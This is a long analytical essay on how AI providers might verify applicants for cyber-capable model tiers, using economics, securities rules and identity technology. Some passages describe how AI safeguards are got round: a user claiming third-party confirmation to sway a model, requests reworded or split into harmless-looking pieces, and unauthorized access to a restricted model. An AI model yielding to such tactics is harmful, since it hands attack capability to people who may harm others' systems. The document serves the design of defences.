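Kumar and Chopra used trivia questions rather than requests for help with an attack, and they did not test safeguards. Still, their result suggests that training models to doubt what users say about themselves may not solve the problem. A model might learn to discount "I am a penetration tester" and still be swayed by a line saying that someone else has confirmed it, even though the user could have typed both.

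Campbell and colleagues note that security teams keep explicit, auditable records of who may do what, and they argue that models should take such authorisation into account. The model would need to receive this information through a channel that the user cannot edit. OpenAI's Daybreak programme does a version of this. GPT-6 Sol refuses fewer requests only on accounts that OpenAI has approved, whatever the user types. But account approval does not establish whether the owner of a particular target has agreed to a test.

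## Deciding when a declaration is enough

Checking every claim on an application form costs money and turns away honest people, sometimes to guard against lies that would gain the applicant nothing. A gatekeeper can instead take the claims one at a time:

1. Work out what an applicant gains by making the claim falsely. If she gains nothing, accept the declaration.
2. Estimate how much more harm a dishonest applicant could do with that gain than without it.
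3. Compare the harm a check would prevent with what the check would cost, including the loss to honest people it turns away.
4. If no check exists, or none is worth its cost, see whether a penalty would deter liars. If it would not, compare the remaining harm with the benefit to honest users, and keep the tier closed if the harm is greater.

### Why a costless statement carries little information

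*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses what happens when someone with private information sends a message to someone else, who then makes a decision that affects them both. Once each side has adapted to the other, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

A numerical version of their model shows why. Suppose an applicant's right level of access is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and every applicant wants 10 more than the gatekeeper would choose to give her. If the gatekeeper believed exact figures, everyone would overstate by 10, so he can't believe them. Applicants can credibly convey only whether their right level is below or above 30. The gatekeeper gives the first group 15 and the second 65, the middle of each range. An applicant whose right level is exactly 30 would like 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65,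 so nobody on either side of her gains by switching groups. If applicants wanted 25 or more extra, even this two-way split would no longer be credible.

The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* describe the two extremes. The sender can reveal everything when both sides want the same thing, but the message carries no information when one side's gain is the other's loss.

Self-declaration does little to separate attackers from defenders at an access gate, because both want to get in. Suppose a gatekeeper admits everyone who ticks "I am a security professional" and refuses everyone else. Attackers and defenders will both tick the box. If 50 in 10,000 applicants plan misuse, so do 50 in 10,000 of those who ticked it, and the gatekeeper is no closer to identifying them. But applicants have no reason to lie about whether they mostly analyse malware or mostly review code if the answer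 only determines which user guide they receive, so the gatekeeper can take that claim on trust.

Real applicants are not all so calculating, since many people in the die-roll experiments told the truth when lying would have earned them more. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from free lying to a setting where people can withhold information but cannot falsify it. Kartik's earlier *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (2003) found that as the cost of misreporting shrinks, the outcome approaches the one in which lying is free. A declaration backed by a trivial penalty is therefore worth little more than one with no penalty, at least from applicants who don't mind lying.

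Robert Townsend's 1979 work on costly verification explains why a gatekeeper need not check everyone. A lender cannot see how much a borrower has earned without paying for an audit. In the simplest version of the model, the best contract sets a fixed repayment, and the lender audits only borrowers who say they cannot pay it. Nobody gains by pretending to have earned enough to repay, so the lender need not audit those who pay in full. Similarly, nobody gains by falsely claiming to need only the standard safeguards. A gatekeeper should therefore check only claims that would unlock capabilities, and use the most expensive checks for claims that would unlock the most. Townsend also found that auditing at random can be cheaper than auditing every suspicious report.

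Anthropic roughly follows this pattern. It asks for more evidence as the tiers become less restricted. A firm that applies for Red Team Access but already qualifies for Defense Access can use the lower tier during the review.

### What a false declaration gains

Anthropic has published a measure of how much each tier adds. It ran its model Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations. Each setting had 50 trials, with five attempts at each of ten challenges. Help Net Security reported the results for the first three settings, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reported the result for the last.

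| Setting | What the safeguards did | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| No programme access | Blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | Blocked 46 trials at some point | 4 (8%) |
| Red Team Access | Blocked none | 34 (68%) |
| No safeguards, standing in for Specialized Access | None in place | 67.6% |

An impostor who gets Defense Access therefore goes from a 0% success rate to 8%, and one who gets Red Team Access reaches 68%. This difference supports Anthropic's decision to let individuals into Defense Access with a passport and a description of their work, while asking testing firms for accreditation or a track record. The 8% is imprecise, though. If the trials were independent, four successes in 50 would fit a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 19%. They were not fully independent, because each challenge appeared five times, and all four successes could have come from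 one easy challenge.

The test cannot show what an impostor gains by moving up from Red Team to Specialized Access. The two tiers are practically equal on these challenges, but Red Team Access still blocks some actions in real time, such as deploying ransomware. The filters stopped nothing in 50 trials, so the benchmark apparently involved few or no such actions.

This is the developer's test of its own safeguards, and the published results leave out several things a gatekeeper would want to know. They cover Opus 5.5 but not the Mythos models, which CNA describes as Anthropic's most cyber-capable family. The reports do not say whether anyone tried to get around a block by rewording the request or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces, as the GTG-1002 operators did. The results also don't cover monitoring, which might lead Anthropic to cut off a real attacker partway through. They don't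 show how often Defense Access wrongly blocks the defensive work it exists to allow, or how well an attacker would do with a freely downloadable model. If such a model could complete 30% of the same challenges, lying to get Defense Access would gain an attacker very little.

### A worked example

These numbers are invented, because no provider publishes real ones. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a tier, and 50 of them intend misuse. If the provider relies on declarations, all 10,000 get in. A check that costs $5 per applicant would stop 40 of the 50 misusers, but it would also wrongly refuse 8% of the other 9,950 applicants, or 796 people. For each misuser stopped, the provider would refuse about 20 honest people and spend $1,250, for a total of $50,000.

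Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much harm a misuser would do and how much an honest person loses when refused. Suppose each wrongful refusal loses useful work worth $500. The 796 refusals then cost $398,000. Adding the $50,000 cost of the checks and dividing by the 40 misusers gives $11,200 per misuser. The check is worthwhile if the average misuser would do more harm than that with access, and otherwise the declaration is enough.

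In general, the break-even harm per misuser is H = (c + (1 − b) × r × B) ÷ (b × s). In this formula, c is the cost of one check, b is the share of applicants who intend misuse, r is the share of honest applicants whom the check refuses, B is the loss to each honest applicant refused, and s is the share of misusers whom the check stops.

There is also an upper limit, which in this example is about $453,000 of harm per misuser on average. Above that, the harm done by the ten misusers who still pass the check outweighs the benefit to the 9,154 honest people admitted, and the provider should find a better check or keep the tier closed. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects both limits.

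| Assumption changed | Honest people refused per misuser stopped | Check pays above (harm per misuser) | Tier should close above (harm per misuser) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | $11,200 | $453,000 |
| 5 misusers instead of 50 | 200 | $112,000 | $4.5 million |
| 500 misusers instead of 50 | 2 | $1,100 | $43,000 |
| Check stops 10 of the 50 misusers | 80 | $44,800 | $113,000 |
| Check wrongly refuses 1% instead of 8% | 2.5 | $2,500 | $488,000 |
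| Check costs $50 instead of $5 | 20 | $22,450 | $408,000 |

The share of applicants who intend misuse matters most here, but providers know least about it. Field studies of misdeclaration don't measure this share, because they mostly count people who lied to get something, many of whom meant no harm to anyone else. Providers can more easily measure how often their check refuses honest people. Cutting that rate from 8% to 1% lowers the break-even harm from $11,200 to $2,500. Making the check free while leaving the rate at 8% would lower it only to $9,950.

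Combining the benchmark results with this example requires the generous assumption that success on a benchmark resembles success against a real company. If each misuser attempts one attack, the expected harm is the chance of success multiplied by the damage. Under Defense Access, with a success rate of 8%, the check is worth its cost if a successful attack does more than $140,000 of damage. Under Red Team Access, with a success rate of 68%, the threshold is about $16,500. If the damage falls between these two amounts, the check is worthwhile only for Red Team Access.

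The average harm per misuser can be misleading when one person would do most of the damage. Suppose 49 of the 50 misusers would each do $1,000 of harm and the last would do $2 million. The average is about $41,000, so the check appears well worth its cost. But if the most dangerous misuser is also the best forger and always gets through, the check stops 40 of the others and prevents only $40,000 of harm, at a total cost of $448,000. A provider that judges its check by the number of impostors stopped would not notice this problem.

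Repeat applications change the figures too. Anthropic lets refused applicants apply again after seven days. If everyone refused in the example tried once more and the check's errors were independent each time, only about 64 honest people would still be shut out, while 8 more misusers would get in. The check would then refuse two honest people for each misuser it stopped, instead of 20. But errors tend to repeat. A volunteer refused for lack of paperwork will probably still lack it a week later, whereas a forger may have learned which document to improve.

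### When a penalty makes a declaration informative

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that offenders weigh what they gain from a crime against the chance and size of the punishment. Four years later, Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the idea to tax returns. In their model, a taxpayer hides some income whenever the expected penalty on each dollar hidden is less than the tax she saves on it. An applicant who cares only about money would likewise lie if the access is worth more to her than the chance of punishment multiplied by its size.

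If a provider closes the accounts of half the users who lie to it, and an account costs $20, a liar loses $10 on average. If the provider instead knows who its users are and catches only 5% of liars, but each one caught has to pay $50,000, a liar loses $2,500 on average. The average loss is 250 times as large even though the provider catches a tenth as many people.

This is why identity checks strengthen declarations but cannot replace them. A passport does not prove that a client authorised a test, but it identifies someone the client or a court can pursue if the claim was false. A freelancer tempted to describe herself as a firm to win a $1,000 job would ignore the first penalty but probably not risk the second. A criminal group that expects to extort $100,000 would ignore both. If the group had a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $2 million to deter it.

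The $2,500 is also the most a liar could expect to lose. One who has only $2,000 expects to lose $100, given a 5% chance of punishment. Someone who uses a stolen passport, or lives where no court will act, expects to lose close to nothing. If an applicant lies about her purpose, the provider may never find out, so the chance of punishment could be far below 5%. Applicants may also care more about the chance of being caught than about the size of the penalty. Becker mentioned that people with judicial experience commonly held this view.

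Large penalties can also deter honest people. If an honest tester thinks there is a 1% chance that the provider will wrongly accuse her of lying, a $50,000 penalty has an expected cost of $500 for her. In the worked example, that would cancel the whole benefit of access, and she would not apply. A provider can reduce this problem by reserving the penalty for deliberate lies about facts that the form states precisely.

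Anthropic's published rules use a weaker sanction, the loss of access, which a firm also risks if it serves clients without approval. An established testing firm might lose a lot of business that way, but an individual on a cheap plan may lose little more than the $20 account. OpenAI's enterprise terms make customers liable for false answers, which is closer to the $50,000 penalty if the company that submitted the form has assets to lose.

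A good deterrent makes further checks less valuable. If the threat of a penalty persuades 30 of the 50 misusers not to apply, a check with the same error rates will stop 16 of the other 20 but still refuse 796 honest applicants, about 50 for each misuser stopped. A provider that has already identified its applicants might do better to investigate a random tenth of them thoroughly, as Townsend's work suggests. At $50 per investigation, this costs the same as a $5 check on everyone. If investigations expose 80% of the liars investigated, each liar has an 8% chance of being caught and, with the $50,000 penalty, an expected loss of $4,000.

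### How US investment rules use declarations

US securities regulators have long had to decide how far to trust declarations. Companies that raise money without registering the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) usually sell mainly or only to "accredited investors". An individual generally qualifies with an income above $200,000 a year, or $300,000 with a spouse, or a net worth above $1 million, according to Legal 500's *SEC Proposes Rule Changes And Seeks Comments On Additional Accredited Investor Pathways* (2026). The amount of checking depends on how the company finds its investors.

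| Type of offering | What the company must do | Role of the investor's own statement |
|---|---|---|
| Private, without public advertising (Rule 506(b)) | Have a reasonable belief that the investor qualifies | Can be enough alongside what the company already knows about her |
| Publicly advertised (Rule 506(c)), ordinary investment | Take reasonable steps to verify that she qualifies | Fills gaps that documents leave |
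| Publicly advertised (Rule 506(c)), high minimum investment | Require a large payment and have no contrary knowledge | Supports the evidence that the payment provides |

Sources differ on when a company using the first route can rely on an investor's statement. National Law Review says it can if it has no information to the contrary. The SEC's *Assessing Accredited Investors under Regulation D* is stricter, saying that a ticked box is not enough under either rule if the company knows nothing else about the investor's finances or sophistication. This is staff guidance without legal force, but it fits the logic of the rule. A company that doesn't advertise publicly often sells to people it already has some relationship with, so it can notice an implausible claim. An online application for an AI tier is more like a public advertisement, because strangers can answer it.

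For advertised offerings, eCFR's *Exemption for limited offers and sales without regard to dollar amount*, the online text of Rule 506, lists ways a company may verify an investor's eligibility. It can review her tax forms for the past two years if she also states in writing that she expects to earn enough this year. It can instead review bank statements and a credit report from the past three months if she also states in writing that she has disclosed all her debts. In both cases, her statement covers what only she knows and others' records don't show. The company can also accept written confirmation from a broker, investment adviser, lawyer or accountant who has checked her status. Once a company has verified an investor, it can accept her written statement for the next five years unless it learns otherwise.

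An AI provider could divide its questions the same way, taking an applicant's employer from a record and her plans from a declaration. But five years would be much too long to rely on a check of her authority over a target, since a client's consent may cover only a week.

Verification under Rule 506(c) was unpopular. National Law Review reported that private issuers largely gave up public advertising and stayed with Rule 506(b). In March 2025 the SEC's staff agreed to an easier method. According to Cahill's *SEC Staff Issues No Action Letter Addressing Accredited Investor Status Verification* (2025), individuals must invest at least $200,000 and entities at least $1 million. Investors must also state in writing that they are accredited and that no third party is financing the minimum investment, and the issuer must not know otherwise. Latham & Watkins, the law firm that asked for the ruling,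 argued in *Latham Letter Begins New Era for Private Capital Fundraising* (2025) that this method avoids steps that slow an offering down or seem intrusive.

The payment works as evidence because a person without money would find it difficult to make. The evidence is imperfect, since somebody could put in her life savings, and the gatekeeper has only her word that nobody lent her the money. Charging a high price for an AI tier would be much less informative, because it would show that the applicant is rich, and an extortion group may be rich while a volunteer who maintains free software usually is not. A difficult requirement helps a gatekeeper only if honest applicants can meet it more easily than dishonest ones.

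The rules also determine who is responsible for an error. PwC's *Section 260 Rule 506* reproduces the SEC's answer that a company keeps its exemption even if an investor turns out to be unqualified, as long as it took reasonable steps to verify her status and reasonably believed that she qualified. A regulator could likewise judge AI providers by the quality of their checks instead of by whether anyone unqualified ever got access. That would reduce the pressure to refuse every doubtful case, but it might also encourage providers to collect documents that satisfy the regulator without stopping many attackers.

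False declarations are more tolerable under investor rules than in a cyber tier. Investor rules exist largely to protect the investor, so a person who exaggerates her wealth mainly risks her own savings, whereas lying to get Red Team Access puts other people's systems at risk.

The SEC is now considering conditions that match its purpose better than wealth, which one of its commissioners has acknowledged is a rough proxy for understanding an investment. In September 2026 it asked for comments on accepting several professional credentials, or a pass in a new exam, instead of wealth. Mondaq's *SEC Advances “Responsible Retailization” Through A Potential Accredited Investor Exam* reports that any adult could take the exam and that a pass would count for ten years. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority would run the exam and give companies a way to confirm that an investor had passed. According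 to A&O Shearman's *SEC Proposal* (2026), whether a credential can be verified publicly or independently is among the things the SEC considers when deciding whether to accept it.

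## Replacing declarations with technical checks

A provider that wants to know whether an applicant works at a university can ask her, or it can get the university to confirm it. A technical check makes her own statement unnecessary if it meets four conditions:

1. The claim concerns a fact that already exists.
2. A reliable source that the applicant does not control can vouch for it.
3. The gatekeeper can bind the proof to the person, account or device that will use the access.
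4. Most legitimate applicants can supply the proof.

Binding, which means confirming that a credential belongs to the applicant, is easy to overlook. A public register may correctly list an accredited testing firm, but anyone can read the register and apply in the firm's name. Security also depends on whether honest applicants can supply the proof. If many can't, the provider has to offer another route, and impostors will choose whichever is easier to cheat.

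| Claim | Who can vouch for it | How to bind the proof | Who can supply it | Can a check replace the declaration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The government that issued the ID | Match a live face to the document, then tie the account to a hardware key | Most adults | Yes |
| Affiliation | The employer or university | Have the applicant log in through its system | Employees and academics, but not the self-employed | Yes, for members of organisations |
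| Professional role | Certifying bodies, vulnerability catalogues | Send a code to the contact listed in the register | Established professionals, but few newcomers | Partly |
| Age | The government that issued the ID | As for identity, or through a digital wallet | Most adults | Yes |
| Location | Network operators, imperfectly | Accept requests only from listed network addresses | Mainly companies with fixed addresses | Partly |
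| Authority over the target | The owner | Have the owner publish a code tied to the applicant's account | Owners, and testers whose clients help | For some systems |
| Purpose | Nobody | Not possible | Nobody | No |
| Future conduct | Nobody yet | Not possible | Nobody | No |

### Matching a document to a face

Companies that verify identity remotely typically ask the person to photograph a passport or driving licence. Software looks for signs of tampering and checks that the printed details are consistent. Many passports also contain a chip that a phone can read. The issuing government signs the chip's contents with a secret key, so changing the name or portrait would invalidate the signature.

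An applicant could present a genuine document stolen from someone else, so a live selfie is used to link the document to her. She films her face, sometimes while turning her head, and the software checks for a printed photo, a replayed video or a computer-generated face. It then scores how closely her face resembles the portrait on the document and accepts her if the score is high enough. Anthropic requires the physical document rather than a photocopy, but when it doesn't also ask for a selfie, someone might be able to pass with a borrowed passport.

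Requiring a higher score stops more impostors but turns away more honest people whose faces have changed or whose cameras are poor. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's programme rules give error rates for these checks. The error rate for a single attempt would understate the risk from a persistent impostor. If the software accepted 1% of impostors' attempts, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 40% chance of getting in. The provider therefore needs to limit attempts as well as choose good software.

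The ID check happens once, but the account may stay open for years. Biometric Update distinguishes this check, which connects a real person to an account, from the hardware key that protects the account at later logins.

### Hardware keys and other ways to bind access

When a user registers a hardware key with OpenAI, the key generates two linked numbers. It sends one, the public key, to OpenAI and keeps the other, the private key, inside the device. At each login, OpenAI sends a new random number, the user taps the device, and the device signs the number with its private key. OpenAI checks the signature with the public key. Because the signature also covers the website's address, a signature captured by a fake login page won't work on the real site.

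OpenAI also checks that the private key is inside a physical device, since software could imitate one and leave the key easy to copy. This check, called device attestation, does not depend on a user's declaration. During registration, the device signs a message about its model with a secret that the manufacturer installed. OpenAI checks the message and accepts only models certified under FIDO2, the industry standard for such devices. It does not accept login credentials stored on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager, and it has excluded two models made by TrustKey.

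OpenAI's hardware key requirement may tie an account to its user less tightly than it seems. OpenAI requires two sign-in methods, but only one has to be a qualifying hardware key. The other can be an ordinary passkey, a login credential that some password managers copy between a user's devices. If that passkey is enough to sign in, a thief who obtains it doesn't need the hardware key. OpenAI could prevent this by requiring the hardware key at every login that enables reduced refusals.

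A user who removes her only qualifying key can lose her Daybreak approval and must then repeat the ID check to get it back. This makes it harder for someone who buys an account to replace the seller's key with his own. But the seller could register the buyer's key alongside hers before handing over the account. Requiring a new selfie whenever someone adds a key would make such a sale harder. A user who has lost every login method can use a saved recovery key, but OpenAI then imposes a 48-hour wait, which gives the rightful owner some time to notice an attempted takeover.

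A hardware key suits a person sitting at a computer, but much of the use of AI models comes from software. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares how computing companies might check customers who train models and customers who use finished ones. A customer who rents computers to train a model is usually easy to identify and commits to a long job. A provider running a finished model receives huge numbers of requests, often from programs, and checking who signed the contract doesn't identify who or what sent each one.

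Organisations therefore need other ways to tie access to the approved customer. OpenAI accepts requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses on an approved list, so someone who stole an API key would also have to send requests through the customer's network. Anthropic recommends that customers replace API keys with Workload Identity Federation, in which the customer's own computer system confirms the identity of the program making a request, and the program receives a short-lived credential. A thief who copies the credential can use it only briefly, but one who controls the program can keep obtaining new ones.

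Anthropic also counts the people with access in Claude Console. If a customer exceeds the limit for Red Team or Specialized Access, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. This stops a firm from quietly adding many more users, though two colleagues could still share one seat.

### Registers, universities and laboratories

Registers are good evidence of a professional role because applicants can't edit them. Anthropic asks applicants for links it can check independently, such as a link to an entry in a certification directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Applicants write their own LinkedIn profiles and can easily alter screenshots. The name in the register must also match the person or organisation that Anthropic is verifying.

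A matching name is weak evidence that an applicant represents a firm, because an impostor can deliberately use a real firm's name. To check, the gatekeeper can send a code to the contact address in the register. Similarly, a bug bounty hunter who claims a well-known profile can add a code from the gatekeeper to its description for a few minutes, which requires being able to log in to the profile. This also helps honest researchers who publish under a pseudonym, since their passports would not match their public work.

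Universities already offer proof of affiliation that is closely tied to the person, through identity federations, which are groups of institutions whose logins other websites can accept. A researcher chooses her university from a list on the website and logs in on the university's own page. The university then sends the website a signed message with agreed details, such as whether she is a student or a member of staff. The website never sees her password. The university can close her login after she leaves, so a provider that repeats the check every few months will find out, whereas a photo of her staff card would keep working for as long as she kept the card.

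A university login doesn't show what someone is trained to do or why they want a model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* describes an OpenAI programme that gives selected developers and government partners access to GPT-Rosalind, a biology model, for work such as vaccine development. Academic, nonprofit, government-affiliated and small-to-midsized teams may apply if they have clear public benefit goals. A federated login could verify that a team is academic, but OpenAI would still have to judge its goals from the application.

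SecureDNA, which is using GPT-Rosalind under this programme, screens orders for synthetic DNA so that manufacturers don't unknowingly supply the ingredients of a dangerous pathogen. Some laboratories legitimately need DNA that this screening would block, and SecureDNA's exemption certificates are meant for their authorised researchers. In such a system, an institution that knows the researcher digitally signs a list of what she may order. The screening software checks the signature and expiry date, then compares the order with the list. It still blocks the order if it contains a dangerous sequence that isn't listed.

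An exemption that covers only what a researcher needs is a better model for AI access than a general "trusted biologist" status. A university's biosafety officer could confirm that a researcher works on one virus, and the provider could relax its filters only for that virus. But a filter would then have to determine whether an answer about that virus would help someone working on another, which it can do much less precisely than software can compare two DNA sequences. The provider also has to trust the officer, who may know the researcher well but feel pressure to sign off.

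### Digital identity wallets

Someone who shows a passport to prove she is over 18 also reveals her name, nationality and exact date of birth. Digital identity wallets can avoid this through selective disclosure. Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) gives the example of a wallet that confirms a user is over 18 without revealing her birth date or identity. The same wallet can hold professional certificates and business licences, so it could eventually support several of the claims applicants make to AI providers.

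In one common design, an authority lists facts about a user, such as her name, birth date and whether she is over 18. It scrambles each fact with a one-way calculation and signs the list of results. When a website asks about her age, the digital wallet on her phone sends the signed list and reveals only the "over 18" fact. The website repeats the calculation on that fact to check that the result is on the list, and checks the authority's signature. The wallet also signs a random number with a private key held on the phone, so someone who has only copied the list can't use it.

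A proof of eligibility that hides the user's name suits an adults-only feature better than a cybersecurity tier. If a provider doesn't know who a user is, it can't sue her for misusing an exploit or easily recognise her when she returns with a new account. Anonymity also makes it hard to detect people lending their proof to others, so one adult could unlock accounts for many teenagers.

AI providers cannot yet rely on the European Union's digital identity wallet. Each member state must offer at least one by 24 December 2026. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three countries had delivered. In October, El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026) named Italy, Greece and Denmark as ready to launch. Another six countries had test versions, 17 were still working on theirs, and Bulgaria admitted that it would be late.

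Even countries with an app had trouble getting it certified. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* reported in November that the European Commission's dashboard listed no national wallet as certified. Jon Ølnes of the identity company Signicat expected that countries might not meet all the formal requirements until late 2027. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported that by 2 December Gatis Ozols, a senior Latvian official, was saying that practically no country would meet the deadline. Latvia's digital development agency plans to have a fully certified wallet in late 2027 or early 2028, and until then the wallet will have limited use in other EU countries.

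Wallets also check the organisations that ask for proof. An organisation has to sign up before it can request data from a wallet, and a company that isn't registered in an EU member state can't do so, even if it has customers there. An American AI provider would therefore need an EU-registered company to sign up. Wallets are also voluntary, and the law protects people who don't use one from being disadvantaged. The provider would have to keep another route open, such as a passport check, and a forger could use that instead.

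### Estimating age

Facial age estimation uses software trained on many photos of people of known ages to estimate a person's age from a selfie, without an identity document. The estimate isn't exact, so providers often set the cut-off some years above the legal limit and ask anyone estimated to be below it for a document.

Suppose that age-estimation software is off by three years on average, with errors following a bell curve around the true age. With a cut-off of 18, about 30% of people who had just turned 16 would pass. Raising the cut-off to 25 would reduce this to about 1%, but about 90% of 20-year-olds and about 9% of 30-year-olds would then fail and have to show a document.

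ChatGPT predicts users' ages from their behaviour. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the system helps decide whether an account belongs to someone under 18 and should have extra protections. The signals include the topics a user discusses, the hours she is active, the age of the account and the age she declared, but OpenAI has not disclosed how it weights them or how accurate the predictions are. Predictions can change, so OpenAI may suddenly move an account to the teenage version after treating it as an adult's for months.

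An adult whom ChatGPT's age prediction system mistakenly places in the teenage version can verify her age with a selfie or, in some countries, a government ID. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI introduced the system after promising adults some content that it had previously restricted. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were stuck in the teenage version and worried about the privacy risks of verifying their age. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how common the mistake is.

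The opposite error, mistaking a teenager for an adult, is less visible because the teenager has no reason to complain. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'* covered a study in which Common Sense Media, an American children's media group, sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts. The study reported problems with age detection, although it mainly examined how well the protections worked on accounts registered to teenagers.

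A hypothetical example shows why OpenAI would need to publish both error rates. Suppose 1,000 users say they are adults, but 100 of them are minors. A system that catches 80% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults would flag 80 minors and 45 adults. More than a third of the people it sent for verification would be adults, and 20 minors would keep adult access without being asked for proof.

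Age prediction can't replace a declaration by itself, because it is a guess based partly on behaviour the user controls. It is more useful for deciding whose declaration to check. The check then has to establish that the person being checked is the account holder. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says that only the teenager, not a parent, can verify the age on her account. But an older brother could take a verification selfie for her, and the age estimate would show only that the person in front of the camera looked like an adult.

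### Proving permission to test a website

Daybreak and the Cyber Verification Program take an applicant's word that she has permission to test a particular system. For websites, part of the technology needed to replace this declaration already exists. Companies that issue website security certificates routinely require site owners to prove that they control their domains.

Suppose that a tester declares permission to test a shop's website. A gatekeeper could ask her to prove control of its domain as follows:

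1. She enters the domain name on the application form.
2. The gatekeeper generates a long random code, records that it belongs to her account, and gives it a one-day time limit.
3. She adds the code to the domain's DNS records, the public entries that tell computers where to find the site.
4. The gatekeeper looks up the records itself and compares the codes.
5. If they match, it adds the domain to her account's list of permitted targets, with an end date.

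A match shows that someone who could edit the domain's records cooperated with the account holder that day. If the tester owns the shop and runs the site on her own server, the gatekeeper needs little else. In other situations, the result can be misleading.

| Situation | Can she pass? | May she test it? | What else the gatekeeper needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own site on her own server | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
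| A client's site | Only with the client's help | Yes, within the contract | The contract's scope and end date |
| Her own site on a server shared with other customers | Yes | Only within the host's rules | The hosting company's consent or published rules |
| Her own domain, pointed at a stranger's server | Yes | No | Proof that she controls the server |
| A former client's site whose records she can still edit | Yes | No | Confirmation from someone in authority |

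The most serious of these cases is a domain that points to a stranger's server. A domain's owner can point it to any address on the internet, so if only the domain were checked, an attacker could register a new one, point it to a victim's machine and receive apparent proof of permission.

The gatekeeper could instead ask the tester to put the code in a file on the website, which requires some control of the server. But an intruder who has already broken into the site could also add the file and get permission to attack it further. Asking for both the DNS entry and the file is safer than asking for only one. The gatekeeper should also repeat the check before each engagement, because the tester could redirect the domain to another server after passing.

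Professional testers mostly work on clients' systems, so the client would have to take part. The gatekeeper could send the client a page that names the tester, the systems and the dates, and ask the client to publish the code to confirm them. This might take a cooperative client ten minutes. However, the technician who edits a large company's DNS records may not have the authority to permit an attack on it. Some companies also don't tell their technicians about a test, to see whether they notice it, and asking one of them to publish a code would reveal the test. In those cases, it would be better to call a senior manager on a number the gatekeeper found independently.

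Shared hosting limits even an honest owner's authority. Her shop's website may share a server with 200 other businesses. She can permit tests of her own pages, but she can't consent on the other businesses' behalf to a test that might crash the server or expose their data.

Anthropic already uses a related check for customers who reach Claude through a cloud platform. On Amazon's platform, an applicant enters her account number and uses a link or command from Anthropic to create a special role in the account. On Google's and Microsoft's platforms, she runs commands from Anthropic. Anthropic then checks that the setup worked, which shows that the applicant has administrator powers over the account.

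Anthropic uses this proof to identify which cloud account should receive access to Claude, not to decide which systems the applicant may attack. But a gatekeeper could also use it to decide whether the applicant may attack systems that run inside the account. This would avoid the misdirected domain problem, because the proof covers the account that contains the machines and not just a name that points to them. The cloud company's testing rules would still apply.

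The provider also has to enforce the list of permitted targets. If it runs the model's tools on its own computers, it can block connections to any address not on the list. If the tools run on the tester's computer, the provider can compare the targets in her requests with the list, but she could disguise a forbidden target as a permitted one.

### Purpose, future conduct and restricted services

Such a check cannot verify the tester's purpose or future conduct, because nobody else has a record of either. Even if a gatekeeper knew her intentions when she applied, she might quarrel with a client a month later and decide to sell what she had found.

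A provider can sometimes replace a promise with a technical restriction. For example, it can limit the model's tools to the client's server, which makes the tester's promise to attack only that server harder to break and therefore less important. This works only for conduct that software can recognise. A network rule can block a connection to the wrong server, but it can't stop the tester from selling the report to a criminal.

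The provider can go further and withhold the model itself, as in the managed services that Anthropic approves. A constrained product does the same through software. Customers use a tool built on Claude, but they can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers give the model their own instructions.

Suppose a small hospital wants Claude to look for flaws in its appointment system. To use the model directly, the hospital's staff would have to show that they were qualified, declare a defensive purpose and promise not to attack anyone else. If a security company runs the model and returns a patch instead, the staff have no chance to ask for an exploit, so their qualifications and most of their possible motives no longer matter. Whoever grants access has to vet one company rather than every hospital that hires it.

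Authority over the target still matters. A criminal could pose as the hospital's owner and ask the security company to examine the hospital's system. He could learn from the findings where to attack, and even a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. Restricted services therefore have good reason to require customers to prove that they control the systems they submit. This should be easier for customers than for a testing firm, since most will own those systems.

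Restricted services also have drawbacks. The security company's staff must review everything they deliver, which is slower than letting customers use the model directly. A constrained product may not suit an unusual system, and researchers can't explore an unfamiliar kind of attack through a tool that returns only patches. Some people will therefore still need direct access and have to pass the stricter checks that come with it.

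### Good checks and the wrong people

Forgery is the most obvious way around a check, and asking for more documents isn't always a good defence. An impostor who can forge a convincing certificate can probably forge a matching contract and test report too, so the three documents may not be independent evidence. A single entry in a register that the impostor can't edit is stronger evidence than all three together.

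Even a perfect ID check can't stop someone from using a bought or borrowed account, because the check verified the original holder. A seller can hand over a hardware key along with the password. Providers can make this harder by asking for a new selfie at unpredictable times and looking for sudden changes in where and how someone uses the account.

Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of AI models. The technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use, but Ansari considers them ready only against users with low to medium capabilities, and only where the company running the model cooperates. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs a model itself. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgment, though a second person rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five.

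People can also gain unauthorized access without lying on an application. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. According to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), they had reportedly used it regularly since, though not for cybersecurity purposes. Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, and that the group located the model partly by using leaked information about Anthropic's past practices.

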